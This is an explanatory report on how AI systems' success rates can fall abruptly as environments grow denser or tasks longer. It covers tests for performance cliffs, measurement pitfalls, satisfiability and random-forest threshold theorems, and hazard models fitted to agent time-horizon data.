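# Sharp drops in AI performance as environments grow more complex, and how to find them before deployment

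## What counts as a sharp drop in performance

People use AI systems under a wider range of conditions than developers test. As the surroundings become more crowded or less familiar, a system may get worse gradually, or it may work almost perfectly up to some point and then fail at nearly everything. Researchers have reported abrupt drops in several kinds of AI system, often under borrowed names such as "collapse" or "phase transition", but they disagree about when the drops are real and what causes them.

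Counting letters is a clear example of a sharp drop. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, showed 205 language models a string of identical letters separated by commas and asked how many letters there were, starting with one letter and adding one at a time. Anthropic's claude-fable-5 gave the exact number at almost every length up to 317, then failed within a narrow band. Five repeat scans of that region put the boundary between 328 and 341. The task does not change at that point, and a person with a pencil could keep counting. The other models lost count in much the same way. Half of the measured limits were 50 letters or fewer, and the highest was 627. Accuracy typically fell from above 80% to below 20% over a range of lengths only a tenth the size of the model's limit.

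A *load* is a measurable amount of complexity in the environment, such as the number of letters in the string. It could be obstacles per square metre for a delivery robot, or the number of available tools or facts to track for a software agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself. *Density* is how many relevant objects, agents, tools or facts the environment holds at once. *Novelty* is how far the environment differs from those in which developers trained or tested the system. Novelty is harder to measure, but even details that look trivial can matter. In Dai and Fan's study, one frontier model counted to 89 when commas separated the letters but only to 19 when section signs did.

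A *performance curve* plots one system's success rate against load, with everything else held fixed. A *cliff* is a fall from mostly succeeding to mostly failing over a small increase in load, and *graceful degradation* is a decline spread over a wide range. The *threshold* is the load at which the curve crosses a chosen success rate or drops abruptly. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), a test suite for software agents, reports a fairly graceful decline. Claude Opus 4.5's score fell from 78.2 with one tool available to 62.3 with seven. It fell more as tasks grew longer, from 82.3 at one turn to 51.2 at seven, but that was still over 60% of the one-turn score.

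Nuclear engineers call the abrupt pattern a "cliff edge effect". The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safety glossary defines it as severely abnormal conditions caused by "an abrupt transition from one status of a facility ..." after a small change in a parameter or an input. For example, a wave just below the top of a sea wall leaves the plant dry, but a slightly higher one floods the generators. The Fukushima Daiichi accident of 2011 gave the idea more weight. Tokai University's slides for an IAEA training course (2024) list a margin to avoid cliff-edge effects among the points the agency reinforced when it revised its requirements for safety assessment. The IAEA's *Evaluation of Design Robustness of Nuclear Installations Against External Hazards* (2024) includes the same margin among the lessons of the accident.

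The idea also applies to AI, but a sharp drop is harder to define for an AI system than for a plant, which is either dry or flooded. Testers estimate the system's success rate from repeated attempts, and somebody has to decide how far and how fast that rate must fall to count as a sharp drop.

### A test for a cliff

Song and Cai (2026), in *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, who ran software agents through simulated tasks, supply a definition that a tester can apply. Put the tested loads in increasing order. Let *s* be one of them, *s⁻* the tested load just below it, and *p* the success rate. A cliff lies at the first *s* for which

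*p*(*s⁻*) ≥ β,  *p*(*s*) ≤ α,  and  *p*(*s⁻*) − *p*(*s*) ≥ δ.

A cliff is a drop in success from at least β at one tested load to at most α at the next, where the drop is at least δ. With β at 80% and α at 20%, the drop is always at least 60 points, so δ matters only if it is larger than that. δ matters more when α and β are close together. With β at 60% and α at 40%, a drop from 61% to 39% would count as a cliff unless δ were more than 22 points.

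Luck can also produce a qualifying pair. With five attempts at each load, a system whose true success rate is 50% at both has about a 1 in 28 chance of succeeding at least four times at the lower load and at most once at the higher. Song and Cai guard against this by running 100 attempts at each setting and testing statistically whether the true fall exceeds 30 points.

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) uses a rival definition, placing the threshold where the performance curve is steepest. This is useful for comparing models, but even a curve that falls gently has a steepest stretch, so finding that point doesn't establish that the drop is sharp.

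The α, β, δ test has its own weakness. It compares neighbouring tested loads, so its result depends on which loads the tester chooses. Suppose success falls in a straight line from 90% at load 10 to 10% at load 20. A tester who tries only those two loads finds a cliff, while one who tries every whole number from 10 to 20 finds ten drops of eight points each and no cliff, even though both measured the system correctly. Any decline from near 100% to near zero counts as a cliff if the tested loads are far enough apart, and no continuous curve does if they are close enough together.

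Song and Cai first tested loads of 5, 10, 20 and 40. Each step doubles the load, which may not count as a small increase. A finer scan later put one model's drop near 14. Dai and Fan tested every length. A fall of 60 points over some 30 letters is about two points per letter, so even their very steep curves would fail a test that compares adjacent lengths. They instead fit the whole record, looking for the cut that best separates lengths with more than half the answers right from lengths with fewer than half. A gradual slope can also produce such a cut, so their evidence for an abrupt drop is how narrow the fall is.

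Guedes and Haeusler (2026), in *The Free Inference Dimension*, found that an apparent jump was gradual when measured in finer steps. Their simulated agent crosses a maze without knowing which of several candidate mazes it is in, by averaging the best moves for all of them. A coherence score of zero or more means that the averaged plan reaches the goal without a collision. When they raised obstacle density in steps of 0.1, the score dropped from 0 to about −0.43 in a single step. In steps of 0.025, the drop was spread over a continuous band of densities 0.10 to 0.15 wide. The two sweeps varied slightly different things (the finer one blocked random free cells in a fixed set of mazes), but the finer data are enough to show how coarse sampling can mislead. The average score in that sweep ran 0, 0, −0.06, −0.25, −0.63, and eventually reached −1. Anyone who sampled only the first and fifth of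 those densities would have seen the score fall straight from 0 to −0.63 and reported a sudden break.

Testers can avoid this problem by fixing the width before testing, along with α, β and δ, and then comparing success at load *s* with success at *s* plus that width. The right width depends on how the system will be used. If the number of people around a robot commonly rises by five within a minute, then a drop in success spread over five people is abrupt for practical purposes, even if it looks smooth when people are added one at a time.

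### Three ways a curve misleads

Even with sensible spacing, a plotted curve can look steeper or gentler than the behaviour behind it.

One cause is the choice of horizontal axis. Suppose an agent completes half of all tasks that take a human one hour, and its chance of failing is the same in each minute of human time.

| Task length (minutes) | 15 | 30 | 60 | 120 | 240 | 480 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
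| Success rate | 84% | 71% | 50% | 25% | 6% | 0.4% |

On a logarithmic axis, where every doubling takes up the same width, these numbers form an S with a shoulder, a steep middle and a flat tail, so performance seems to drop sharply at around an hour. On an ordinary axis, the shoulder disappears, and the fall is fastest at the start and slows from then on. The success rate falls 16 points in the first 15 minutes and about one point in the 15 minutes after the four-hour mark. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, pointed out this resemblance to an S-curve when proposing the constant-risk model for real agents. Ord has since dropped the claim that the risk is constant, but the axis changes the curve's apparent shape whether or not that claim holds.

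Scoring can be even more misleading. If rising load lowers the accuracy of each step in a 20-step task from 99% to 90%, the average number of correct steps falls from 19.8 to 18, a small decline. But if errors are independent, the chance of getting all 20 steps right falls from 82% to 12%, which meets the test for a cliff with β at 80% and α at 20%.

In 2023 this arithmetic was central to a dispute about "emergent abilities", skills that seemed to be absent in small language models and to appear suddenly in larger ones. The dispute concerned model size rather than load, but the problem is the same. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo rescored the answers of OpenAI's GPT-3 family to multiplication and addition problems. When they counted wrong tokens (the small pieces of text that a model writes one by one) instead of requiring a perfect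 match, the sudden jump became a steady climb. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, they found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scores, both of which mark an answer either right or wrong. They also blamed thin data, because a low success rate can look like zero when there are few questions, and gradual improvement can look sudden when few model sizes are tested.

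A pass mark can have the same effect even when errors don't multiply. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general case, in which a hidden score changes smoothly but the test records only whether it clears a fixed mark, so the recorded result can jump from 0 to 1. For example, as a room fills up, a robot's smallest clearance might shrink steadily from six centimetres to four, to two, to nothing, but the test records a collision only at the last step.

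But changing the score does not smooth out everything. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), performance turned upward at the same point in training under three different scores, two of them continuous. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), models that differed only in their random seed still fell into separate clusters under a continuous measure of error. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) treats the dispute as unresolved and criticizes the formula that Schaeffer and colleagues used to screen for jumps, which divides the total change by the typical step. Results of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% get only 8.5 on that formula, below the cut-off for a jump, even though the last step is 70 points. If the same results appeared in reverse order as load rose, the first drop, from 90% to 20%, would pass the α,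 β, δ test.

The per-step score helps explain such a drop, but there is also a practical reason not to dismiss it. If one wrong step ruins the job, 12% is the score that matters to whoever ordered it.

Averaging across sites causes the opposite error, because it hides cliffs. Suppose the same robot works in ten warehouses, and in each one it works perfectly up to some number of obstacles and then fails completely. In the first warehouse it fails from 11 obstacles upward, in the second from 12, and so on up to 20 in the tenth. The average success rate falls from 100% to zero in ten steps of ten points, which looks like graceful degradation even though performance drops abruptly in every warehouse. If the same sites enter the average at every load, the average cannot fall faster than the steepest site. But if testers use easy sites for low loads and hard sites for high loads, the average can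 show a cliff that no site has.

Dai and Fan avoided the problem by rescaling each model's results to that model's own limit before overlaying them. The limits varied by two orders of magnitude, so a plain average would have shown only a gradual decline. The modest declines in GuardianAgentBench are averages over three software frameworks, so performance could have fallen more steeply in one of them.

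Something similar affects the best-known curves for AI agents, in which the research organisation METR plots success against the time humans need for a task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that in 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs, the agent either solves the task every time or never does. If the runs were independent, this would be true of about 60%. Much of the smoothness therefore comes from mixing tasks an agent can do with tasks it can't. Zhao also proves that the same smooth curve can arise whether the risk of failure rises, stays level or falls during a task. None of this demonstrates a cliff in any single task, since METR's data do not contain the same task at two lengths.

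### Three explanations for a fall

Suppose a fall survives all these checks. It still has at least three possible explanations, and they call for different remedies.

A score may drop sharply because the task has become impossible. In 3-SAT, a logic puzzle, the solver looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three variables. *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (2026) recounts that almost all randomly generated puzzles have a solution when there are few conditions relative to variables, and almost none do once the ratio of conditions to variables passes about 4.26. If a perfect solver earned a point for each solution, its score would drop sharply at that ratio. A perfect robot's score would also drop sharply once obstacles closed every route through a room. A test case that no system could solve is an *infeasible instance*, and a tester who leaves such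 cases in will mistake their impossibility for a failure of the system. The remedy is to remove those cases from the score or to test whether the system notices that it should stop.

A sharp drop may come from ordinary errors piling up. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs, every added disk roughly doubles the number of moves. A player who gets each move right 99% of the time has a 73% chance of finishing five disks (31 moves) but an 8% chance of finishing eight (255 moves), with no change in accuracy per move. Utsho and colleagues give this calculation, yet they suppose that genuine step-by-step reasoning would decline gradually and that an abrupt collapse points to shallow pattern matching. Song and Cai also expect accumulated errors to cause a relatively gradual decline. The Hanoi figures show that steepness alone can't rule out accumulated errors,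 at least when difficulty is measured by the number of disks and the number of moves grows exponentially. Reducing the error rate per step and providing chances to correct errors would help with this kind of failure.

The third possibility is a breakdown of ability, in which the system gets worse at each individual step once the load passes some point. The counting experiment is good evidence for this. Every counting task has a correct answer, which rules out infeasibility. If claude-fable-5 had a constant risk of error at each letter and a 50% chance of success at 317 letters, its success rate would have dropped below 80% at around 102 letters and would not have reached 20% until about 736. A constant risk always spreads that fall over a sevenfold increase in length, but Dai and Fan observed it over a range of roughly a tenth of the model's limit. A constant error rate therefore can't explain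 the drop, although the shape of the curve doesn't identify the cause. Explanations can also combine, as when the error rate rises moderately and the task also gets longer.

### Why abruptness matters for safety

Two systems with the same average success rate can pose quite different dangers. Suppose five load levels are equally common in use. As load rises, system A succeeds 100%, 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% of the time, and system B succeeds 100%, 100%, 100%, 0% and 0% of the time. Both average 60%. If the developer tests only the three lowest loads, system A shows a steady decline, and extending that line happens to predict its success rate at the two highest loads correctly. System B succeeds every time in the same tests, so the developer deploys it.

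In use, operators of system A see failures become more common as conditions worsen, and can slow down or hand control to a person. Operators of system B may get no warning from the success rate. Its failures also tend to happen together, because machines in the same place meet the same conditions. If forty robots share a station concourse when the crowd passes the threshold, a supervisor assigned to rescue one robot will have to rescue all forty.

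A cliff isn't always worse than a gradual decline. If operators can reliably hold the load at or below the third level, system B never fails, while system A fails one time in five. A cliff is dangerous when operators don't know where it is or can't stay away from it. Nuclear safety rules address this by requiring a margin. Setting one for an AI system means finding the threshold and then keeping the permitted load well below it.

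## Mathematical results: when the task itself becomes impossible

A sharp drop is easiest to prove when the only question is whether a solution exists. Mathematicians have proved such drops for flight through a random forest and for logic puzzles with random conditions. In both, the chance that a solution exists falls abruptly from one to zero at a fixed level of difficulty, so even a perfect system would fail above that level.

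### A bird in a random forest

Karaman and Frazzoli's *High-speed Flight in an Ergodic Forest* (2012) asks how fast a bird can fly through an endless forest without hitting a tree. The forest is a flat plane and the trees are disks. In the simplest version, all trees have the same radius and are placed independently at random, with a fixed average number per square metre. The bird moves forward at a constant speed ν and can slide sideways in either direction at any speed up to 1.

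The positions that the bird can reach form a cone ahead of it with an angle of 2 arctan(1/ν), which is 90° at speed 1, about 11° at speed 10 and less than 4° at speed 30. In front of each tree there is therefore a wedge of positions from which the bird cannot swerve enough to miss the trunk. At high speeds the wedge is about ν tree radii long. Where the wedges of two neighbouring trees overlap, a collision is also unavoidable from a further region in front of both, because every path from there leads into one wedge or the other. These larger regions can overlap in turn.

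Karaman and Frazzoli proved that, with probability one, the forest contains an endless collision-free path if the bird flies below a critical speed, and no such path if it flies above that speed. Above the critical speed, every planner eventually steers the bird into a tree, even one that knows the position and size of every tree in advance.

The proof has two steps. First, if a forest contains an endless path, it still contains one after the whole forest shifts by a metre, because the path shifts with it. In an *ergodic* forest, roughly one whose distant parts are almost independent, any property that survives such shifts has a probability of exactly zero or one. Second, a slower bird can follow any path that a faster bird can, so the probability of an endless path never rises with speed. As speed increases, the probability can therefore change only once, by dropping from one to zero. The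 same reasoning gives a critical tree density for a bird of fixed speed, since adding trees can only block paths.

The first step fails without ergodicity. Karaman and Frazzoli's counterexample is a forest that is sparse throughout with probability *q* and dense throughout otherwise. At a suitable speed, a path exists in the sparse version but not in the dense one, so the probability of a path is *q*, which can be any number between zero and one.

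The theorem also requires an infinite forest. In a forest with one tree of radius 1 metre per 100 square metres, a bird flying straight gets through 50 metres more than a third of the time, at any speed. Karaman and Frazzoli proved that at high enough speeds the chance of surviving for a time *T* shrinks at least exponentially as *T* grows, whatever the planner. On a short flight, then, the bird faces a risk of collision that grows with distance, rather than a certain collision.

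The theorem concerns whether a safe starting point exists anywhere. A bird placed at random can be unable to avoid a crash even at a low speed, because it may start right in front of a tree. As speed rises, the wedges lengthen and the share of safe starting points shrinks, reaching zero at the critical speed. The success rate of randomly placed birds may therefore fall gradually towards the critical speed, even though the change from some safe path existing to none is abrupt.

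### Percolation

The two-step proof doesn't locate the critical speed, and even allows it to be zero or infinite. Karaman and Frazzoli used percolation theory, the study of when random pieces join into an infinite connected whole, to find bounds on it. The standard example is an infinite square grid of streets in which each block is open with probability *p*, independently of the others. If *p* is below 1/2, every connected set of open streets is finite. If *p* is above 1/2, there is exactly one infinite connected set, with probability one. A small change in *p* near 1/2 can therefore determine whether anyone can travel arbitrarily far.

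For the forest, they divided the plane into triangles and counted a triangle as open if no tree stood in it. When open triangles connect endlessly, the bird has a path, which gives a speed that is certainly safe. They then drew a rectangle inside the region each tree blocks. When these rectangles enclose every gap, the bird has no path, which gives a speed that is certainly too high. With one tree of radius 1 per 100 units of area, their formulas put the critical speed between about 14 and 440 times the bird's top sideways speed. They therefore proved that the threshold exists but located it only roughly, and they used simulations to narrow the range.

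### Random logical constraints

A *clause* is one condition in a 3-SAT puzzle, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The load is the ratio of clauses to variables.

A count shows why solutions run out as clauses are added. With *n* variables there are 2ⁿ ways to assign true and false, and each random clause rules out one in eight of them. After *m* clauses, the average number of solutions is 2ⁿ × (7/8)ᵐ, which drops below one when the ratio of clauses to variables passes about 5.19. With 100 variables and a ratio of 6, the chance that any solution exists is at most about 1 in 50,000. The real threshold is lower because a few puzzles with very many solutions raise the average.

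The drop is abrupt because variables "freeze". *The satisfiability conjecture for random k-SAT formulas* (Gamarnik, 2026) calls a variable frozen if it has the same value in every remaining solution. A new clause makes a solvable puzzle unsolvable only if all three of its variables are frozen at values that violate the clause. If a tenth of the variables are frozen, a random clause has a 1 in 8,000 chance of making the puzzle unsolvable. If half are frozen, the chance is 1 in 64. In a puzzle with 10,000 variables, adding 64 clauses raises the ratio of clauses to variables by only 0.0064, so a heavily frozen puzzle is likely to become unsolvable after a very small increase in the ratio.

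Mathematicians took more than three decades to prove that the threshold settles at a fixed value. Vašek Chvátal and Bruce Reed stated the conjecture in 1992. In 1999 Ehud Friedgut proved that the drop gets ever narrower as puzzles grow. Vorobyev (2026) explains in *An upper bound of 4.268 for the random 3-SAT satisfiability threshold* that this result still allowed the drop's location to shift from one puzzle size to the next. Gaia Carenini ruled this out in 2026, and OpenAI soon produced a second proof, which Gamarnik's paper sets out for human readers.

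Physicists had long predicted a threshold of about 4.267. Achlioptas and Vorobyev (2026), in *The random k-SAT threshold is at most the survey propagation prediction*, proved that it is no higher than 4.26678429403, which matches the prediction. The lower bound is much further from the predicted value. Hajiaghayi and Sorkin (2003), in *The Satisfiability Threshold of Random 3-SAT Is at Least 3.52*, used an algorithm that solves almost all large puzzles with a ratio below 3.52. No one has yet proved that the threshold equals the predicted value.

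Giving partial credit for each satisfied clause would hide this threshold. Panchenko (2026), in *The satisfiability threshold for random K-SAT and the zero-temperature Mézard-Parisi formula*, showed that in large puzzles above the threshold, even the best assignment breaks at least some fixed share of the clauses. But that share starts from zero at the threshold and grows continuously, so a perfect solver's partial-credit score would decline smoothly. If the test counted only complete solutions, the score would drop sharply.

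Puzzles near the threshold are also the hardest to search. Peter Cheeseman and colleagues noticed in 1991 that hard instances of many search problems lie near such a transition, and *Hard and Easy Distributions of SAT Problems* (Mitchell, Selman and Levesque, 1992) reported the same for random 3-SAT. With few clauses, there are so many solutions that a solver soon finds one. With many clauses, it reaches a contradiction after a few guesses. In between, it may have to follow a wrong guess a long way before discovering that it fails. *The SAT Phase Transition* (Gent and Walsh, 1994) reported this easy-hard-easy pattern in several kinds of random puzzle. The pattern makes test results near the threshold hard to interpret, because the solvable puzzles get harder just as the unsolvable ones become common.

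### How finite size blurs a threshold

These theorems describe what happens as puzzles and forests become infinitely large. In a small problem, the sharp threshold becomes a gradual change, which can also happen at a different point.

Consider the smallest possible case of 3-SAT, with only three variables. There are eight assignments, and each clause rules out exactly one, so the puzzle becomes unsolvable only when all eight possible clauses have turned up. If clauses are drawn at random and repeats are allowed, the chance that a solution remains is:

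| Clauses per variable | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a solution | 99% | 91% | 75% | 58% | 42% | 30% | 10% |

The chance falls from 91% to 10% as the load nearly triples. It passes 50% at a ratio of about 6.5, with no abrupt change at 4.267.

Larger puzzles match the theorem more closely. In K-Dense's *Random 3-SAT Phase Transition Benchmark*, half the puzzles were solvable at a ratio of 4.37 with 50 variables and at 4.27 with 100. The benchmark had only 1,120 puzzles, about 35 for each of its 32 combinations of size and ratio, so the second decimal place means little. The transition may narrow slowly as puzzles grow. Gamarnik's bound on the typical spread, measured in clauses per variable, shrinks in proportion to *n* to the power −1/6, where *n* is the number of variables, so halving the bound takes 64 times as many variables. The true spread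 may shrink faster.

Karaman and Frazzoli saw the same effect in simulated forests of about 50,000 trees each. The transition was rapid but not instantaneous, and seemed to sharpen when they used more trees. A room with twenty obstacles is much closer to the three-variable puzzle than to an infinite forest, so its chance of having a clear route will probably decline over a wide range of densities, even if an infinite version would have an exact threshold.

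### What the theorems leave open

A real system can fail long before its task becomes impossible. *The Algorithmic Phase Transition of Random k-SAT for Low Degree Polynomials* (2021) distinguishes the highest ratio of clauses to variables at which solutions exist from the highest ratio at which a fast algorithm can find them. When each clause has ten variables instead of three, the predicted limit for solutions is about 709 clauses per variable, but one simple algorithm is guaranteed to work only up to about 102. Better algorithms handle higher ratios, but when clauses are long, all known fast algorithms still stop well short of the limit.

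The bird has a similar problem if it can't see far. If it must choose between two gaps that look identical, and one closes just out of sight, a safe path exists but no planner can do better than guess. Karaman and Frazzoli note that when the bird's view is limited, a planner may fail even though a path exists. Their critical speed is therefore an upper limit on performance, and only measurement can show how far below it actual robots start to fail.

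Real surroundings are also rarely random in the way the theorems require. Karaman and Frazzoli cite a finding that about 30% of forest inventory plots in Finland fit the independent placement of trees that their bounds assume. Their existence theorem covers many other ergodic forests, but people design warehouses and streets to have a way through, and pedestrians step aside. A designed space can be passable at densities that would block a random one, though a single locked door can block it. Most robots can also stop, unlike the bird in the theorems.

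Even among random puzzles, a case whose load is far from the threshold can be hard. Gent and Walsh (1996) found regions where puzzles were usually easy but occasionally extraordinarily hard. A tester who samples a few cases there could easily miss the hard ones.

### Checking that hard cases can be solved

Suppose a robot reaches its goal in 90% of the rooms that have a clear route, however crowded they are. If every room has a route at low density but only one in ten does at high density, the robot's raw success rate falls from 90% to 9%. This passes the test for a cliff with β at 80% and α at 20%, although the robot's ability hasn't changed. Before blaming a system for a sharp drop, testers need to establish that the hard cases had solutions. Without this check, they can report a false "collapse", as happened when researchers gave language models River Crossing puzzles that had no solution.

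Testers can check whether each case is solvable by running an exhaustive solver or, for a robot, by searching the full map for a route. They can then score the system on the solvable cases and separately report what share was unsolvable at each load. This works only when the solver can finish, so it may rule out the large, hard cases that testers most want.

The alternative is to start from a solution. Achlioptas, Gomes and colleagues (2000), in *Generating Satisfiable Problem Instances*, built a generator that starts with a completed Latin square, a grid in which every symbol appears once in each row and column. The generator erases some of the entries and leaves the solver to fill them in. Every puzzle made this way has at least one solution, and the number of erased entries controls the difficulty. Someone testing a robot can do the same by fixing a route first and placing obstacles around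 it. The route has to suit the robot's width, speed and turning circle, and the robot must be able to find it with its own sensors.

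## Statistical models: how small errors add up over long tasks

A system that rarely makes mistakes can still fail at a long, solvable task, because longer tasks offer more chances to go wrong. Statistical models predict how quickly success rates should fall as tasks get longer. They also set a limit on how steep a drop accumulated errors can explain.

### Multiplying the risks

Suppose a task has *n* steps and the system gets each step right with probability *q*. Errors are independent, and a single error ruins the result. The chance of getting two steps right is *q* × *q*, and every further step multiplies it by *q* again, so

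success = *q*ⁿ.

With *q* at 0.99, success falls like this:

| Steps | 10 | 35 | 69 | 100 | 230 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 90% | 70% | 50% | 37% | 10% |

For small error rates, the number of steps at which the chance of success falls to 50% is about 0.69 divided by the error rate. Cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1% therefore moves that point from 69 steps to 693. Tests of single steps can easily miss this difference. A tester who tries 100 separate steps has a 37% chance of seeing no errors from a system with the 1% error rate.

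### The half-life model

Real tasks don't come divided into equal steps, so researchers often measure a task's length by how long a person takes to complete it. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on software tasks, ran AI agents on the same tasks, and fitted a curve relating each agent's success rate to the human working time. An agent's 50% *time horizon* is the human working time at which its curve crosses 50%. The agent usually works several times faster than a person.

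Ord applied the *q*ⁿ formula to these results, using minutes of human time instead of steps. The *hazard* is the chance of failing at the next step, given success so far. If the hazard is the same in every minute, an agent has a half-life, like a radioactive isotope, equal to its 50% time horizon. Doubling the length of a task then squares the success rate. In Ord's example, an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

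Under this model, an agent's 80% horizon is about a third of its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon is about a seventieth. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would be 99% reliable only on tasks of 52 seconds or less. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original data, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. That ratio, about a quarter, is close enough to the predicted third to fit the model, given the noise in the data.

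People did better on long tasks than the constant-hazard model predicts. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which implies a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at repairing earlier mistakes, or that the pattern could come from averaging over people of different ability.

In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant hazard. A new analysis had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which engineers use for the lifetimes of machine parts. If *h* is the 50% horizon, the curve for tasks of length *t* is

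success = (1/2)ˣ, where *x* = (*t*/*h*)ᵏ.

When *k* is 1, this is the half-life model. The hazard falls as the task goes on if *k* is below 1 and rises if *k* is above 1. The fitted values were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people.

The choice of *k* matters most far from the 50% horizon. For an agent with a one-hour horizon, changing *k* from 1 to 0.6 raises the predicted success rate on eight-hour tasks from 0.4% to 9%, but cuts the longest task the agent can do with 99% reliability from 52 seconds to 3 seconds. Ord also compared the Weibull curve with METR's S-shaped curve, which fits the data slightly better and gives 99% horizons about 20 times longer. These fits therefore can't be used to estimate high-reliability horizons with any confidence.

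### METR's latest time horizons

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists values from METR's data file as it stood in October 2026:

| Model | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon | 80% horizon as a share of 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes | about 1/6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes | about 1/5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes | about 1/10 |

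The half-life model predicts a third in the last column, and a Weibull curve with *k* at 0.6 predicts about a seventh. The newer AI models fit the revised account better, although the wide intervals leave this quite uncertain. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the intervals are so wide because METR had few very long tasks and often had to guess how long people would need for them, and because the best models were close to solving the whole collection. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that collection.

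*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published by METR on 20 November 2026, gives new results on a harder collection of tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human times in the new collection are estimates.

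Horizons also depend on the kind of work. Faisal reports that the writer Ramez Naam used the AI companies' internal data to calculate 80% horizons on real-world tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolating from METR's chart gives horizons 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times would also matter. An error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every variation.

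Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty for an AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A performance curve plotted against human time will look flat between 2 and 30 minutes and steeper after that, even if nothing about the agent changes at 30 minutes.

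### The largest drop that accumulated errors can cause

If the hazard is constant, doubling the load turns a success rate of *p* into *p*². A 90% success rate falls to 81%, and an 80% rate falls to 64%. The largest possible drop from one doubling is 25 percentage points, from 50% to 25%.

This limit also applies to a mixture of tasks, but only if the mixture is the same at both loads. If some tasks are harder than others but each has a constant hazard, every task loses at most 25 points, so their average does too. If the hazard falls during the task, the limit is even lower.

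Accumulated errors can cause a larger drop if the opportunities for error grow faster than the load. Twenty robots on a warehouse floor form 190 pairs that could collide, and forty robots form 780, about four times as many. If every pair carries the same small risk, doubling the number of robots changes the success rate from *p* to roughly *p*⁴. The largest possible drop is then from 63% to 16%, or 47 points.

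The same calculation works for other rates of growth. In the table, the expected number of errors is proportional to the load raised to a power, and that exponent plays the same role as *k* in the Weibull curve.

| Power of the load | 0.37 | 0.6 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest drop when load doubles (points) | 9 | 15 | 25 | 47 | 65 |

A constant hazard can't explain a fall in success of more than 25 points over one doubling of the load, and a fall of more than 47 points also rules out errors that grow with the square of the load. Testers have to allow for chance when they apply these limits. With 100 attempts at each load, a true drop of 25 points will usually appear as a drop of between 12 and 38.

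Load also has to be measured by the number of chances for error. One extra disk in the Tower of Hanoi roughly doubles that number, so it can lower the score by 25 points by itself. A constant error rate can't explain the drops in Dai and Fan's letter-counting test. A faster-growing number of chances for error is hardly more plausible, because the expected number of errors would have to grow with about the twentieth power of the length.

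### Why a horizon curve doesn't reveal the hazard

The fitted *k* of 0.6 suggests that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task, but it could also come from mixing easy and hard tasks. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 15 minutes on half of the tasks and 4 hours on the other half. Its average success rate is 45% at one hour, 36% at two hours and 25% at four. A single constant hazard would give only 20% at two hours, the square of the one-hour rate, so the hazard appears to fall even though it is constant within every task. The average declines slowly because nearly all the successes at longer durations come from the easier tasks.

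METR's tasks do vary this much. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, an agent running GPT-5 succeeded in every attempt at about a third of the tasks, failed every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Ord had mentioned the problem in a footnote in 2025. Zhao proved that the same curve can fit a falling, constant or rising hazard whenever it puts the 80% horizon below a quarter of the 50% horizon. The fitted curves for all three models in the table of horizons meet this condition. A fitted *k* of 0.6 shows only that *k* within tasks is at least 0.6.

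Running each task more than once can narrow this down. Two runs of a task have twice the expected errors of one run, so under a constant hazard, both are as likely to succeed as a single run of a task twice as long. The equivalent single task is only 1.4 times as long if the hazard rises with *k* at 2, and four times as long if it falls with *k* at 0.5. In one of Zhao's examples, three agents have the same curve for single runs, and therefore the same 50% horizon, but different values of *k*. On tasks of that length, two runs both succeed 33% of the time if *k* is 0.8, 36% if it is 1 and 43% if it is 2.

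This method assumes that runs are independent once the difficulty of the task is fixed. If runs launched together all fail because of the same faulty server, their agreement makes the hazard seem to rise. The method also assumes that the spread of difficulty is the same for short and long tasks.

When Zhao applied the method to METR's data, the main analysis pointed to a rising hazard for all five leading models in the older release and nine of ten in the newer one. When the analysis included only tasks that people had been timed on, the counts dropped to three of five and none of ten. None of the formal analyses found evidence of the falling hazard that Ord had inferred from the single-run curve.

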